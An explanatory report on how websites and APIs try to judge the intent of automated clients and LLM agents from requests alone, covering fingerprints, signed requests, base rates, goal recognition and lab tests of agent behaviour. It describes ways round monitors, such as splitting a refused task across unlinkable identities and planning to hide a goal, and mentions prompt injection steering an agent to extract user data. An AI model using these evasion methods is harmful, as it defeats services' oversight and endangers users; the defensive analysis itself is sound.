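# Judging the Intent of Unknown Automated Agents from Their Requests Alone

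## What a service sees and what it is trying to judge

Websites and application programming interfaces (APIs, the entry points through which one program calls another) get much of their traffic from software. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that software generates between 30% and 50% of all web traffic. Some of this software indexes pages for search engines, some checks that a site is up, and some tests stolen passwords for criminals. In the last few years, it has also come to include LLM agents, which are programs in which a large language model chooses the next action in pursuit of a task, such as finding and buying a pair of shoes. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and gives it its task.

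A service that receives requests from such a program usually doesn't know the model, its instructions or the operator. It has the request stream, which is everything it records about the requests: their content, order and timing, network and browser details, and any account the client uses. Judging the sender's intent means working out from that record alone whether the sender is benign. The service cannot put off this judgement for long, because sending the requested page already means deciding to serve the client.

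### One session, layer by layer

An unknown client opens an online shop's home page, searches for a running shoe, filters by size, opens a product page, checks the stock of three sizes, puts one pair in the cart and arrives at the login page. It has done nothing wrong so far. It could be a customer's shopping assistant, a reseller's bot watching for scarce stock, or a tool that browsed first to look ordinary and is about to try a list of stolen passwords. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) built a similar session into a test website and recorded the traces seven AI agents and 56 students left as they worked through it.

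The shop first sees the client's IP address, which it needs in order to reply. It can use the address to look up the client's network, its rough location, and whether a reputation service has linked the address to abuse or to a data centre. None of this identifies a person. An agent that runs on a customer's laptop shares the customer's home connection, and an agent in the cloud can route its traffic through other people's home connections. Fayolle and colleagues observed the cloud versions of two agents, BrowserUse and Skyvern, routing their traffic this way. Each agent's requests came from more than thirty networks, and the reputation service classed at most 2% of their addresses as belonging to data centres.

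The TLS handshake, which sets up encryption, comes next. The client opens it with an unencrypted message listing the ciphers, protocol versions and extensions it supports. This list depends on the software library in use, so it is often characteristic of a particular kind of software, and a widely used tool called JA4 condenses it into a short code. But an agent that drives an ordinary copy of Chrome sends Chrome's usual handshake.

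Every request carries HTTP headers, in which the client gives its browser (the User-Agent line), its preferred language, the page it came from and any cookies the shop set earlier. The client writes these headers itself and can give false information. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, for example, the open-source crawling tool Crawl4AI reported an older browser version than its real one.

If the client is a full browser, the shop's page can run a script that reads the screen size, installed fonts, time zone, number of processor cores and much else. The script can also log key presses, scrolling and mouse movement, including how many milliseconds a key stays pressed. A set of such technical or behavioural traits that tends to identify a kind of client is called a fingerprint. In both research teams' tests, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores.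 Wang and colleagues derived 418 features from browser traits and 50 from behaviour.

The server's log records the order and timing of actions, such as a search before a product page or the seconds between one stock check and the next. When a visitor logs in, the shop can also see the account's age, past orders and delivery addresses. Accounts and cookies let the shop treat many requests as a linkable group, meaning requests it can tell come from the same source. Without them, it has little more than the IP address and the fingerprint to link one visit to another.

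Whoever sends a request may be using a stolen account. In credential stuffing, attackers try stolen username and password pairs in bulk against a login page. *Additional 2025 DBIR research on credential stuffing* (Langlois, 2025) describes attackers who try each account only once, hide behind proxies and alter their headers so that their attempts blend into ordinary logins.

Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) sorts these signals by how much choice the client has in providing them. A client must send an address and normally has to complete a handshake, but its headers and credentials are optional. The server adds its own observations, such as the time of arrival.

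A service sees much less when an agent calls an API directly or fetches a page as plain text without a browser. No scripts run, so the service can't collect screen sizes, fonts, mouse movements or keystrokes. It still sees the address, the handshake, the headers, any key or account the client presents, and the content, order and timing of the calls. On a web page, the missing data is a clue that the client is automated, because nearly every shopper's browser runs scripts. Fayolle and colleagues found that the ordinary chat assistants ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity typically fetch pages this way, and judged them trivial to detect or block. The same clue doesn't help on an API, because legitimate clients don't run browser code there either.

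Where the browser layers exist, they mostly describe the machine and the harness, which is the software that turns a model's decisions into clicks, keystrokes or API calls. Fayolle and colleagues swapped the underlying model in several agents and found no significant change in the handshake. If replacing the model doesn't significantly change the handshake, giving the same model a different task is unlikely to. The shop therefore has to look for signs of purpose in what the client requests, in what order, and under which account.

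### Automated, identified, understood

Discussions of bots often conflate three questions: whether a client is automated, which agent it is, and what it is trying to do. Different evidence bears on each.

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle or background check meant to let people through and stop programs. It tests only whether the client is automated, and it has become weak evidence even of that. Two of the agents that Fayolle and colleagues tested, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past every defence on the test sites, including CAPTCHAs. A visit can also be partly human and partly automated, so neither label fits all of it. Lee and Elmore report in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* that sessions in Cloudflare's traffic often pass from a person to an agent and back, as when someone browses a shop by hand and leaves the checkout to an assistant.

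A service can identify an agent by comparing fingerprints, which distinguish agent products with high accuracy in laboratory tests. It can also rely on the agent to identify itself. The main effort to make such a declaration hard to forge is Web Bot Auth. Meunier and Major (2026) describe it in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. The agent's provider holds a private cryptographic key and publishes the matching public key at a web address. The agent signs part of each request with the private key and names that web address in a header. The service fetches the public key, checks the signature, and can then recognise, limit or block that web address much as it would an IP address.

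A valid signature proves that someone holding the key signed the message. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether the request is authorised. They also accept that an agent can abandon one web address and start again at another, because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. Cloudflare reports that OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud division sign the requests that leave their platforms. The same signature can therefore cover one customer buying shoes and another probing for weak passwords.

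The remaining thing to judge is purpose, which is what the operator or the agent is trying to achieve, as opposed to the effect its requests have on the service. A companion IETF draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let an agent publish a machine-readable card stating its identity, its purpose and the request rate to expect from it. The purpose is self-declared, so a dishonest operator can state a false one. A service can later check the agent's behavior against the card, for example by seeing whether a declared price-comparison agent ever requests the login page.

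The three answers partly depend on one another. An operator who signs requests has a reputation to lose, and a client that forges its browser version gives the shop some reason for caution. But these are weak signs of intent, since operators also hide their agents because they expect sites to block them or because they want anonymity. Whether a visitor is automated also doesn't determine whether it is welcome. As Cloudflare writes, "There are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans." Wang and colleagues built their classifier to detect agents "regardless of intent". Even if the shop knew for certain that its visitor was ChatGPT Agent, it might still not know whether the next request would be a purchase or the first of ten thousand password guesses.

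### What "benign" could mean

In everyday use, "intent" means the operator's purpose, which could be benign, such as buying shoes, or malicious, such as emptying other customers' accounts. The shop's log may look the same in both cases up to the login page.

LLM agents complicate this because they choose their own intermediate steps and may end up pursuing something their operators never wanted. Wang and colleagues mention one way this can happen, prompt injection, in which a malicious website plants instructions that the agent follows, for example to extract its user's private data. The agent's aim can then be harmful even though its operator is an innocent customer.

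A site can instead count a client as benign if the client follows the site's rules. The best-known rules are in robots.txt, a file that lists the paths crawlers should avoid. The IETF's *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the 2022 standard for the file, says crawlers "are requested to honor" these rules, which are "not a form of access authorization". Sites also set rules through terms of service and request limits. Cloudflare's test for a "verified" bot, as Lee and Elmore describe it, is of this type, since it requires the bot to declare itself honestly and not abuse the trust it has earned. But compliance is an unreliable sign of intent. An assistant that fetches a forbidden page for a blind customer breaks a rule but may hurt nobody, and a fraudster with a stolen card can fully comply with robots.txt.

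The remaining sense is harm to the service or its users, which can occur without bad intent. For example, crawlers that gather training data for language models sometimes reload dynamic pages several times a day, and Fayolle and colleagues note that the load can accidentally take a site down.

Services usually judge rule-keeping and harm because they can see evidence of these in the requests, such as a thousand failed logins. They can't see the operator's purpose, which is in a person's head or in a prompt on another machine, or the agent's aim, which is somewhere in a model's computation. Cloudflare's examples of what a site owner needs to know are similarly practical: whether the traffic is an attack, whether a crawler's load is in proportion to the visitors it sends back, and whether someone is gaming the advertisements.

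A service still cannot ignore purpose entirely. A shop that acts only after harm has occurred has to absorb that harm, so it tries to predict what a client will do at the login page, which is close to guessing why the client came. Some rules also concern events that the server never observes, such as a ban on training models with the site's text. Cloudflare points out that a website usually cannot know whether a response goes to one reader or into a larger system. Some harm comes to light only through an outcome label, which is later evidence, such as a disputed payment, that shows whether an earlier request was abusive. The service therefore has to act on a forecast that will sometimes be wrong.

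### Error rates and the base rate

A detector's false positive rate is the share of benign traffic that it flags as abusive. Its precision is the share of flagged traffic that is actually abusive. The base rate is the share of all traffic, flagged or not, that is abusive. Precision depends on the base rate, so a 1% false positive rate does not mean that 99% of flags are right.

Suppose a shop receives 1,000,000 automated sessions, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are abusive and the other 999,000 are benign. A detector that catches 95% of the abuse flags 950 abusive sessions. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,990 benign ones. Of the 10,940 flagged sessions, 950 are abusive, so the detector's precision is about 8.7%.

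In general, if b is the base rate, d the share of abuse that the detector catches and f the false positive rate, then

precision = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f).

When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless f is tiny too. In the example, raising d from 95% to 100% lifts precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%. To reach 90% precision, the shop has to cut the false positive rate to about 0.01%, or one benign session in ten thousand.

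| Base rate | False positive rate | Abusive sessions flagged | Benign sessions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 950 | about 100 | 90.5% |
| 12% | 1% | 114,000 | 8,800 | 92.8% |
| 19% | 1% | 180,500 | 8,100 | 95.7% |

(All rows assume 1,000,000 sessions and a detector that catches 95% of the abuse.)

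The argument comes from intrusion detection, the search for break-ins in a computer system's logs. Axelsson set it out in 2000 in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, using the example of a small installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day. Each intrusion touches about ten records, so about 2 in 100,000 records belong to an intrusion. Even a detector that never misses an intrusion needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits such a system, and that catching a larger share of intrusions hardly matters by comparison.

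Detectors still do not meet that requirement. Two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning intrusion detectors still raised about one false alarm per 100 benign events, with rare exceptions raising one per 1,000. The top two rows of the table show these rates.

In the worked example, 50 of the 989,060 unflagged sessions are abusive, about 1 in 20,000, so a client that the detector doesn't flag is very probably harmless. This is mostly because of the low base rate, since only 1 in 1,000 of all sessions is abusive.

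The lower two rows show how much the detector's usefulness depends on where in the site it sits. Langlois found in the logs of single sign-on providers (companies that handle logins for other firms) that credential stuffing made up a median of 19% of each day's login attempts over two years. The figure was 12% at small organisations, and the worst single day reached 44%. At base rates like these, the detector that was nearly useless across the whole shop becomes quite good. The shoe shop's client is also more likely to be abusive at the login page than it was at the search box, even if nothing about the client has changed. These figures describe the providers' customers, and a given shop's rate may be very different. A service rarely knows its own base rate well, because measuring it would require knowing which sessions were abusive.

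### The cost of each mistake, and the responses between allow and block

What to do with a flagged session depends on the harm a false alarm does, as well as on precision. In Axelsson's setting, a false alarm wasted a security officer's time, and an officer who got too many would start to ignore them. When a shop blocks flagged sessions automatically, a false alarm turns away a customer, who may buy elsewhere.

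If turning away a benign client costs the shop $20 in lost profit and admitting an abuser costs it $180, blocking a session pays only when the chance that it is abusive exceeds 20 / (20 + 180), or 10%. In the worked example, 8.7% of flagged sessions are abusive, just below that threshold, so blocking them all would prevent $171,000 of abuse but lose $199,800 in profit. If each admitted abuser instead takes over an account at a cost of $2,000, the threshold drops to about 1% and blocking is clearly worthwhile. These figures are invented, but real costs differ at least as widely between a product page, where an unwanted reader costs the shop very little, and a login or payment page.

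The harm also falls more heavily on some people than on others. Mobile and home internet providers that are short of addresses have hundreds or thousands of subscribers share a single one. Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, studied these shared addresses in Cloudflare's traffic in 2024 and 2025. On average, a smaller share of their requests looked automated than at other addresses (7% against 13.1%), yet websites throttled them three times as often. Address sharing is most common in Africa and parts of Asia, so a rule that treats a busy address as a suspicious client does most of its harm there. The subscribers affected have done nothing to cause this, and few know that they share an address.

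Because errors are this common and this unequal, a choice between serving and blocking is too coarse, and services use a range of responses in between. The mildest is to slow the client down. The US standards agency NIST, in its authentication guidelines (SP 800-63B-4), requires services to limit failed login attempts. A limit barely affects an honest customer who mistypes a password, but it considerably hinders a credential-stuffing tool if the service can link the tool's attempts to one another or to one account. It does little against an attacker who tries every account once, from a new address each time, because few failures accumulate for any one account or address.

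A service can also challenge the client with a CAPTCHA, demand a second login factor such as a code sent to a phone, or require proof of work, a small computation that is trivial for one visitor but burdensome for a crawler making millions of requests. Under the Web Bot Auth draft, it can refuse an unsigned request with an error code requesting a signed retry. These measures let the service act on a suspicion well below the threshold for blocking. Suppose a challenge costs the shop $1 per benign client in annoyance and stops half of the abusers. Applied to the same flagged sessions, it loses $9,990 and saves $85,500, whereas outright blocking lost money. This result depends on the challenge stopping abusers more often than customers, an assumption weakened by LLM agents that solve CAPTCHAs.

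Lee and Elmore describe some less conventional responses. A queue lets a legitimate shopping agent through at a pace the site can handle. A maze of machine-generated pages wastes a crawler's time, and a harsher version serves false content, such as made-up prices or stock levels. At 8.7% precision, the harsher version would give false prices to about ten benign clients for every abusive one, including assistants choosing shoes for a paying customer. It therefore suits only cases where the service is nearly sure that the client is abusive.

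They also propose blocking, challenging or allowing suspected bots at random, to limit what a client can learn from the response. If a shop always returns the same refusal, the developer of a malicious bot can vary one trait at a time, see which version gets through, and work out the shop's rules. An adaptive client, one that changes its behaviour in response to the service, could do the same within a single session. Randomness makes each probe less informative, but it also means treating some honest clients arbitrarily.

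## What requests can and cannot reveal in principle

A service that tries to predict what a client will do at the login page faces a problem that researchers in automated planning call goal recognition. The task is to work out, from some of an agent's actions, which of a list of possible goals it is pursuing. Theorists can assume an observer with advantages that no website has, such as exact knowledge of what every action achieves and unlimited computing power. If even that observer cannot determine an agent's purpose, better detection software will not be able to either.

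### Inferring a goal from actions

Most of this work rests on Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when evidence arrives:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The prior, P(goal), is how probable the goal was before the observer saw anything. The likelihood, P(actions | goal), is how probable these actions would be from an agent with that goal. The observer multiplies the two for each goal on the list and rescales the results to add up to 1.

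The likelihood is hard to get, because it requires knowing how agents with each goal behave. Many earlier systems relied on a library of known plans. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the library with a planner, a program that searches for a cheap sequence of actions that reaches a goal. For each goal G, the planner looks for the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O and the cheapest plan that does not. The difference in cost gives the likelihood:

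Δ = cost of G with O − cost of G without O

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ))

A goal scores well if the observed actions lead directly toward it and badly if they are a detour. The constant β sets how strongly the observer expects agents to prefer efficient plans.

Suppose the operator of a ticket site believes that 90% of its automated visitors want to buy a seat at one concert and 10% want to record the price of every event. A visitor that has looked at one event now opens the page of a second. For a buyer, this detour raises the number of requests from seven to eight, so Δ is 1. For a price scraper, getting the second price by another route would take three more requests, so Δ is −3. With β = 1, the likelihoods are 0.27 for the buyer and 0.95 for the scraper, and the probability that the visitor is a scraper rises from 10% to 28%. With β = 3, the probability rises to 70%, because a very efficient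 buyer would rarely take the detour. With β = 0, which means expecting no efficiency, it stays at 10% whatever the visitor does.

The same request can be strong evidence of intent or none, depending on how rational the observer assumes the visitor to be. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) reaches the same conclusion with a different model, in which an observer who expects inefficient behaviour finds all goals equally likely, even after watching part of the agent's route.

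Where the assumption holds, the method works well. Ramírez and Geffner tested it on simulated problems, including one in which a hacker had about fifteen possible goals, each a combination of breaking into, vandalising and stealing from various servers. When the observer saw only 10% of the hacker's actions, the true goal was always among the top-ranked ones, with an average of 1.8 goals sharing the top rank. When the observer saw half of the actions, the true goal was the only top-ranked one. But every possible goal was an attack, all had equal prior probabilities, and the true goal was always among them. A website has to distinguish attacks from far more common benign visits, and nobody can list every reason a client might have for visiting.

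### How long two purposes can look the same

A service also needs to know how early it can tell two goals apart. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) introduced a measure called worst-case distinctiveness (wcd), which is the largest number of actions an agent following an optimal plan can take before its goal becomes clear. The goal is unclear as long as the actions so far could begin an optimal plan for two different goals. In the paper's example, an airport hall has domestic gates on one side and international gates on the other. A passenger can walk four steps straight ahead before having to turn, so the wcd is 4.

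Suppose a purchase on the ticket site takes seven requests: home page, search, event page, seat map, seat selection, login and payment. A price scraper follows the same route as far as the seat map, reads the prices and moves on to the next event, so it shares four requests with the buyer. A reseller who wants forty seats makes the same seven requests as the buyer before starting again, so the wcd of the site is 7.

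Keren and colleagues prove that the plans for two goals can share at most the whole of the shorter plan. The buyer and the reseller share that much, so the site has already sold the first tickets by the time their requests diverge. If the reseller makes each purchase from a new account and address, their requests never visibly diverge.

A site can lower its wcd by changing its own layout. In the airport, one barrier just past the entrance cuts the wcd from 4 to 0 without lengthening anyone's walk, because passengers then have to choose a side at once. A ticket site could publish a feed of all its prices. An efficient scraper would then start with the feed, so its first request would distinguish it from a buyer. The feed would not help distinguish the reseller from the buyer, because both need the same pages.

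These results assume that agents take a shortest route, that actions have predictable effects and that the observer sees everything. *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019) relaxes some of these assumptions. If passengers may waste up to two steps, the airport's wcd rises from 4 to 6, the single barrier no longer helps, and returning the wcd to 0 takes three barriers. Likewise, a scraper with two requests to spare could select seats and log in before turning back, and would then share six requests with the buyer. If the observer can't see some actions, an agent's goal may go unrecognised even after the agent does something that fits only that goal. A website can't see all of a client's actions when the client does part of its work on other sites.

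The 2019 paper also distinguishes agents that ignore the observer from those that try to help it and those that try to hide their goal. The airport results cover only the first kind. A client that publishes an honest description of its purpose is helping the observer. A client that wants to hide its goal can run the observer's calculation itself and pick actions that make another goal look likely. However, *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) recounts that every route has a last point at which this works.

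### Adding up evidence from many requests

One request rarely shows whether a client is abusive, but weak evidence accumulates over many requests. It is easiest to track as the odds of abuse, which are the probability of abuse divided by the probability of no abuse. Each new request multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often abusive clients make that request than benign ones do.

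Suppose that one client in a thousand is abusive, the base rate in the earlier example. The prior odds are then 1 to 999. If each request is twice as common among abusive clients, the odds double every time:

| Linked requests | Odds of abuse | Probability of abuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 4 to 999 | 0.4% |
| 7 | 128 to 999 | 11.4% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 999 | 50.6% |
| 13 | 8,192 to 999 | 89.1% |
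| 14 | 16,384 to 999 | 94.3% |

The fourteenth request takes the probability past 90%, but the service can do this multiplication only if it can tell that all fourteen came from one source. If the client spreads the same requests over seven identities that the service cannot link, they look like seven clients with two requests each. Each apparent client then has about a 0.4% chance of being abusive, which gives the service no reason to act on any of the requests.

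The number of requests needed also depends on the base rate of abuse. At a login page where 19% of attempts are abusive, the median in Langlois's data, six such requests are enough to raise the probability of abuse above 90%.

The calculation also requires each request to be new evidence. Fourteen reloads of one page over a bad connection are closer to one observation than to fourteen. A request that benign and abusive clients make equally often has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged however many times it arrives. The seven requests that the buyer and the reseller share have ratios close to 1.

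Network defenders have used the same reasoning against port scanners, programs that try one address after another in search of a vulnerable machine. In *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004) examined connection logs from two research laboratories and found that scanners mostly try addresses where nothing answers, while ordinary visitors mostly connect successfully. Their algorithm treats each success or failure as evidence, and it usually identified a scanner after four or five attempts. The system both laboratories used at the time waited until a source had tried twenty different addresses. A few attempts can be enough when the signal is strong. For example, if failures were four times as common among scanners as among ordinary visitors, five in a row would multiply the odds that a source is a scanner by 1,024.

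This is about as good as the favourable case gets in practice, and its limits also apply to websites. Jung and colleagues had no independent record of which sources were really scanners, and they admit that their evaluation is nearly circular. They counted each IP address as one client and did not try to detect scans spread over many addresses. They also point out that some search engines scan for harmless reasons, and that each site's policy determines whether it considers such a scan benign. Their algorithm detects scanning very quickly but does not identify its purpose.

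An attacker who wants to stay below such thresholds needs many identities. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, asked how many one participant could obtain in a peer-to-peer network, where computers rely on one another without a central authority. Two strangers can prove directly that they are distinct only by doing something that one of them could not do alone, such as solving two hard computational puzzles in a short time. Douceur proved that tests of this kind are weak for several reasons:

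- An attacker with a hundred times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as a hundred participants.
- Unless the network tests everyone at the same moment, the attacker can solve one puzzle, then reuse the same machine to solve the next under a new name, without limit.
- If accepted identities can vouch for new ones, an attacker who controls enough of them can admit any number of others.

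Proof of work makes visitors spend computation on each new identity, but because a website cannot test all its visitors at once, it does not limit how many identities a patient attacker can collect. Unlike a peer-to-peer network, a website can turn to an authority, such as a bank, a phone company or an identity provider. Some sites do this implicitly. A site that treats an IP address as a person relies on the organisations that allocate addresses, and Douceur warned that an apparently unrelated change to such a mechanism can undermine the systems that depend on it.

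### Why behaviour does not settle preferences

Even if linking works perfectly and the service can watch everything one client does, it can't deduce the client's preferences. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this by describing an agent as a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function represents the agent's preferences by assigning a value to each action in each situation. The planner turns those preferences into behaviour, and it contains all of the agent's competence, biases and mistakes. The observer sees the behaviour, π, and looks for a pair that produces it, so that p(R) = π.

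Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a possible planner that produces that behaviour regardless of the reward function. The argument already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, so more observation can't resolve the ambiguity.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, doesn't work for inferring what an agent wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. One sensible explanation is that a client wants running shoes and is good at getting what it wants. Reversing both parts gives a client that hates running shoes and always does what it wants least. This client behaves identically, and its description is hardly any longer. An agent that wants nothing and just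 happens to follow the policy π is about as simple as an explanation can be. The result depends on using a reasonable programming language, a condition they define only partly. They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, which they support with arguments but do not prove.

The same requests can come from a harmful aim pursued competently or a harmless aim pursued badly. For example, a client that sends 300 wrong passwords for one account could be a competent attacker, or it could be a badly built assistant trying its owner's old passwords. To choose between these explanations, the service has to assume something about how competent its clients are.

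People constantly judge one another's motives and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and that observation alone cannot supply these "normative assumptions". It is uncertain whether assumptions that work for people also work for LLM agents, since an agent's typical mistakes may not resemble a person's.

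The theorem would matter little to a service that cared only about harm and could already predict everything the client will do, as the theoretical observer can. But a real service has seen only a handful of requests and has to guess the client's purpose to predict the rest, so the ambiguity still matters.

### Whether separate clients are working together

Requests alone also don't settle what a client could do with the answers it has received, even if a service sets aside the question of the client's preferences. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows this for services that give access to a language model, where someone might collect answers that are harmless one by one but harmful together. Safety depends on what the paper calls an access coalition, a party that can bring together all the answers it receives. The service sees only groups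 of requests that it can link to each other. One coalition can be behind many of these groups, and one group can contain several coalitions, as when unrelated people share a connection.

Harmless requests show the same problem. Suppose a city's information site receives questions from three clients it cannot link. One asks when the museum opens, another which bus goes there, and the third what a family ticket costs. The clients may be working for three strangers, or for one parent who combines the answers into a plan for Saturday. The wording, order, timing and addresses of the requests can be the same in both cases. The only difference is then how the answers are used, which the site can't see.

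Sun and colleagues prove that no defence can tell such cases apart by imagining the same defence running in both worlds with the same random numbers. The first request is the same in each world, so the defence makes the same decision. When the next request arrives, the history is still the same, so the next decision is too, and this continues to the end. Nothing the defence has seen or done can then show which world it is in. Further analysis of the requests doesn't help, because classifier scores, summaries and even the language model's internal activations are all calculated from those requests and are therefore the same in both worlds.

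The argument also applies to the ticket site, where ten unlinked accounts that each buy two seats could belong to ten couples or to one reseller.

### The price of blocking everyone who looks alike

A defence can still block requests without knowing which world it is in, at some cost to benign users. Sun and colleagues calculate the best exchange rate available. Their ideal defender has the complete history of requests, correct labels for the linkable groups, unlimited computing power and exact knowledge of what each request would provide. The attacker needs several answers, or pieces, to complete a task and requests each of them once, following a fixed plan. Some benign users request the same pieces for reasons of their own, and these are the matched benign requests. Nothing the defender can see distinguishes the attacker's request from them. Under these conditions,

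minimum attack success = max{0, 1 − B/D}

Here B is the expected number of matched benign requests that the defender blocks during one complete run of the attack. D is the number it would have to block to stop the attack with certainty. D equals the sum, over all tasks, of the number of matched benign requests for the piece of the task that has the fewest. Attack success is the success rate on the task the defence protects worst.

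The formula can be derived from a single task whose rarest piece is also requested by ten benign users. The attacker's request could equally be any of the eleven, so a defender that blocks it half of the time also blocks, on average, half of the ten benign ones. To stop the attack every time, the defender must block all ten. If it may block only one benign request on average, it has to accept an attack success rate of at least 90%. Its best strategy is to toss one secret, weighted coin for the whole run and, depending on the result, block either every request for the rarest piece of each task or nothing.

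To test this, Sun and colleagues built 91 cyber security programming tasks that commercial language models refuse to do, divided into 365 pieces. When each piece is matched with exactly one benign request, D is 91, so full protection means denying 91 of the 365 benign requests, or 24.93%. In their full collection of 11,393 matched benign requests, D is 1,998, or 17.54%. If the defender may deny only 1% of that collection, the formula gives a minimum attack success of about 94%.

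Understanding the requests better would not let a monitor stop these attacks without denying benign requests. In the experiments, a monitor with perfect knowledge of what each request provides kept a separate tally for each group of requests it could link, and an attacker who used a new identity for every request got past it every time. When the monitor kept one tally for all users, it stopped every attack but denied 22.34% of the matched benign requests, because it added up answers that had gone to unrelated people. A hypothetical defender that knew who was pooling answers would stop every attack without denying any benign requests.

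Real detectors showed the same pattern. Sun and colleagues scored eight of them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Five scored at least 0.969 at telling requests for the relevant pieces from ordinary traffic. But all eight scored between 0.49 and 0.54 at telling the attacker's original requests from matched benign ones, after the researchers removed a block of standard text that gave the benign ones away. With denials capped at 1% of matched benign requests and 0.5% of ordinary ones, the best practical defence in the main test still let 97.64% of attacks succeed.

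A defender can deny far fewer benign requests when benign users are recognisable. If the same benign groups keep returning for the same pieces while the attacker arrives under new identities, the defender can admit the regulars and block the newcomers. Sun and colleagues could then stop every attack while denying about 0.80% of matched benign requests, compared with 17.54% when every benign user was also new. Retries remove most of this advantage. When the defender can deny at most 1% of benign requests, attack success rises from zero to 37.09% if the attacker can try twice for each piece, and to 92.10% with sixteen tries.

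A site whose customers mostly return and log in is therefore much easier to defend than one whose visitors are mostly anonymous. But honest newcomers suffer, because the defender treats them exactly as it treats attackers.

### What the proof assumes and what escapes it

The formula's most important assumption is that the attacker's request is equally likely to be any of the requests for the same piece, given everything the service can see. An attacker who reuses an address or phrases requests oddly breaks it, and the defender can do better than the formula implies. The formula also assumes that the attacker has no other way to complete a task and that no two tasks need the same piece. When tasks share pieces, one block can disrupt several of them. In Sun and colleagues' data, raising the shared fraction from zero to 80% lowers the cost of full protection from 17.54% to 13.41%.

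The argument about the two worlds requires far less, only that pooling answers leaves no trace in what the service observes. A careless attacker may fail to achieve this in practice.

The percentages come from artificial traffic. Language models wrote the benign requests, and the researchers chose how to group them because public data sets do not show who pools answers. The 24.93% figure is therefore not a forecast of how much a particular website would have to deny.

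Since the limit applies to anything calculated from the request record, a service can escape it by getting information from elsewhere. Sun and colleagues list payments, reputation, privacy-preserving credentials, reliable identity linking, trusted reports of outcomes and knowledge of who receives the answers. A service can also make it harder to create new identities or try repeatedly, or restrict what a client can do with what it receives. With these measures, visitors without a bank card or a phone may lose access, others give up some privacy, and attackers look for ways around each one.

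The ticket site, for example, could print a name on every ticket and have staff check it at the door. The ten accounts would look the same in its log as before, but a reseller would need to find the people who will use the tickets before buying them.

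## Laboratory tests of recognising AI agents

Identifying the software behind a request is much easier than finding out who will combine the answers. At least five research teams published laboratory tests of identifying agents in 2026. They sent known agents to websites, recorded the traces each visit left, and used them to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples. They then checked whether the classifier could identify the agent behind visits not in its training data. The researchers had launched the agents themselves, so they knew the right answer for every visit, whereas Jung and colleagues had no such record for the port scanners they studied.

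Most of the teams report a score called F1. For a given agent, it combines precision, which here means the share of visits attributed to the agent that really came from it, with recall, the share of the agent's visits that the classifier attributes to it:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A score of 1 means no mistakes, and a low value for either part lowers the score. Researchers usually average the scores when there are several agents.

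### Typing, scrolling and mouse movement

Wang and colleagues tested seven agents: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Atlas browser, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and the open-source BrowserUse and Skyvern. Each agent made 1,000 visits to the test website, divided among three tasks: booking a flight, putting three keyboards in a shopping cart, and posting a summary of a forum discussion. The 56 students made another 546 visits from their own computers.

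The classifier reached an F1 of 0.82 using browser traits alone. Its mistakes mostly involved Atlas, BrowserUse and Claude for Chrome, which had identical traits when they ran on the same Mac. It reached 0.9994 using behaviour alone and made no mistakes when it used both.

Mouse movement was one of the clearest differences between people and agents. A person's pointer passes through many positions on its way to a button, but in these tests the agents' pointers appeared at the button and clicked.

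Typing was just as distinctive. The students left an average of 120 milliseconds between keys, and the gaps varied widely. BrowserUse left about 5 milliseconds, Manus left 1.4, and Claude for Chrome left less than 1, all with very little variation. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted their text instead of typing it. ChatGPT Agent used the Windows shortcut, Ctrl+V, even when it reported running on a Mac. Skyvern often typed an entry, deleted all of it and typed a differently worded one, possibly because its model was trying out alternatives.

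The agents also scrolled in jumps, whereas people scroll smoothly. Skyvern and Manus tended to jump straight to the element they needed, which suggests they were reading the page's underlying code. Others scrolled down in short bursts, as a program would if it needed a new screenshot after each step.

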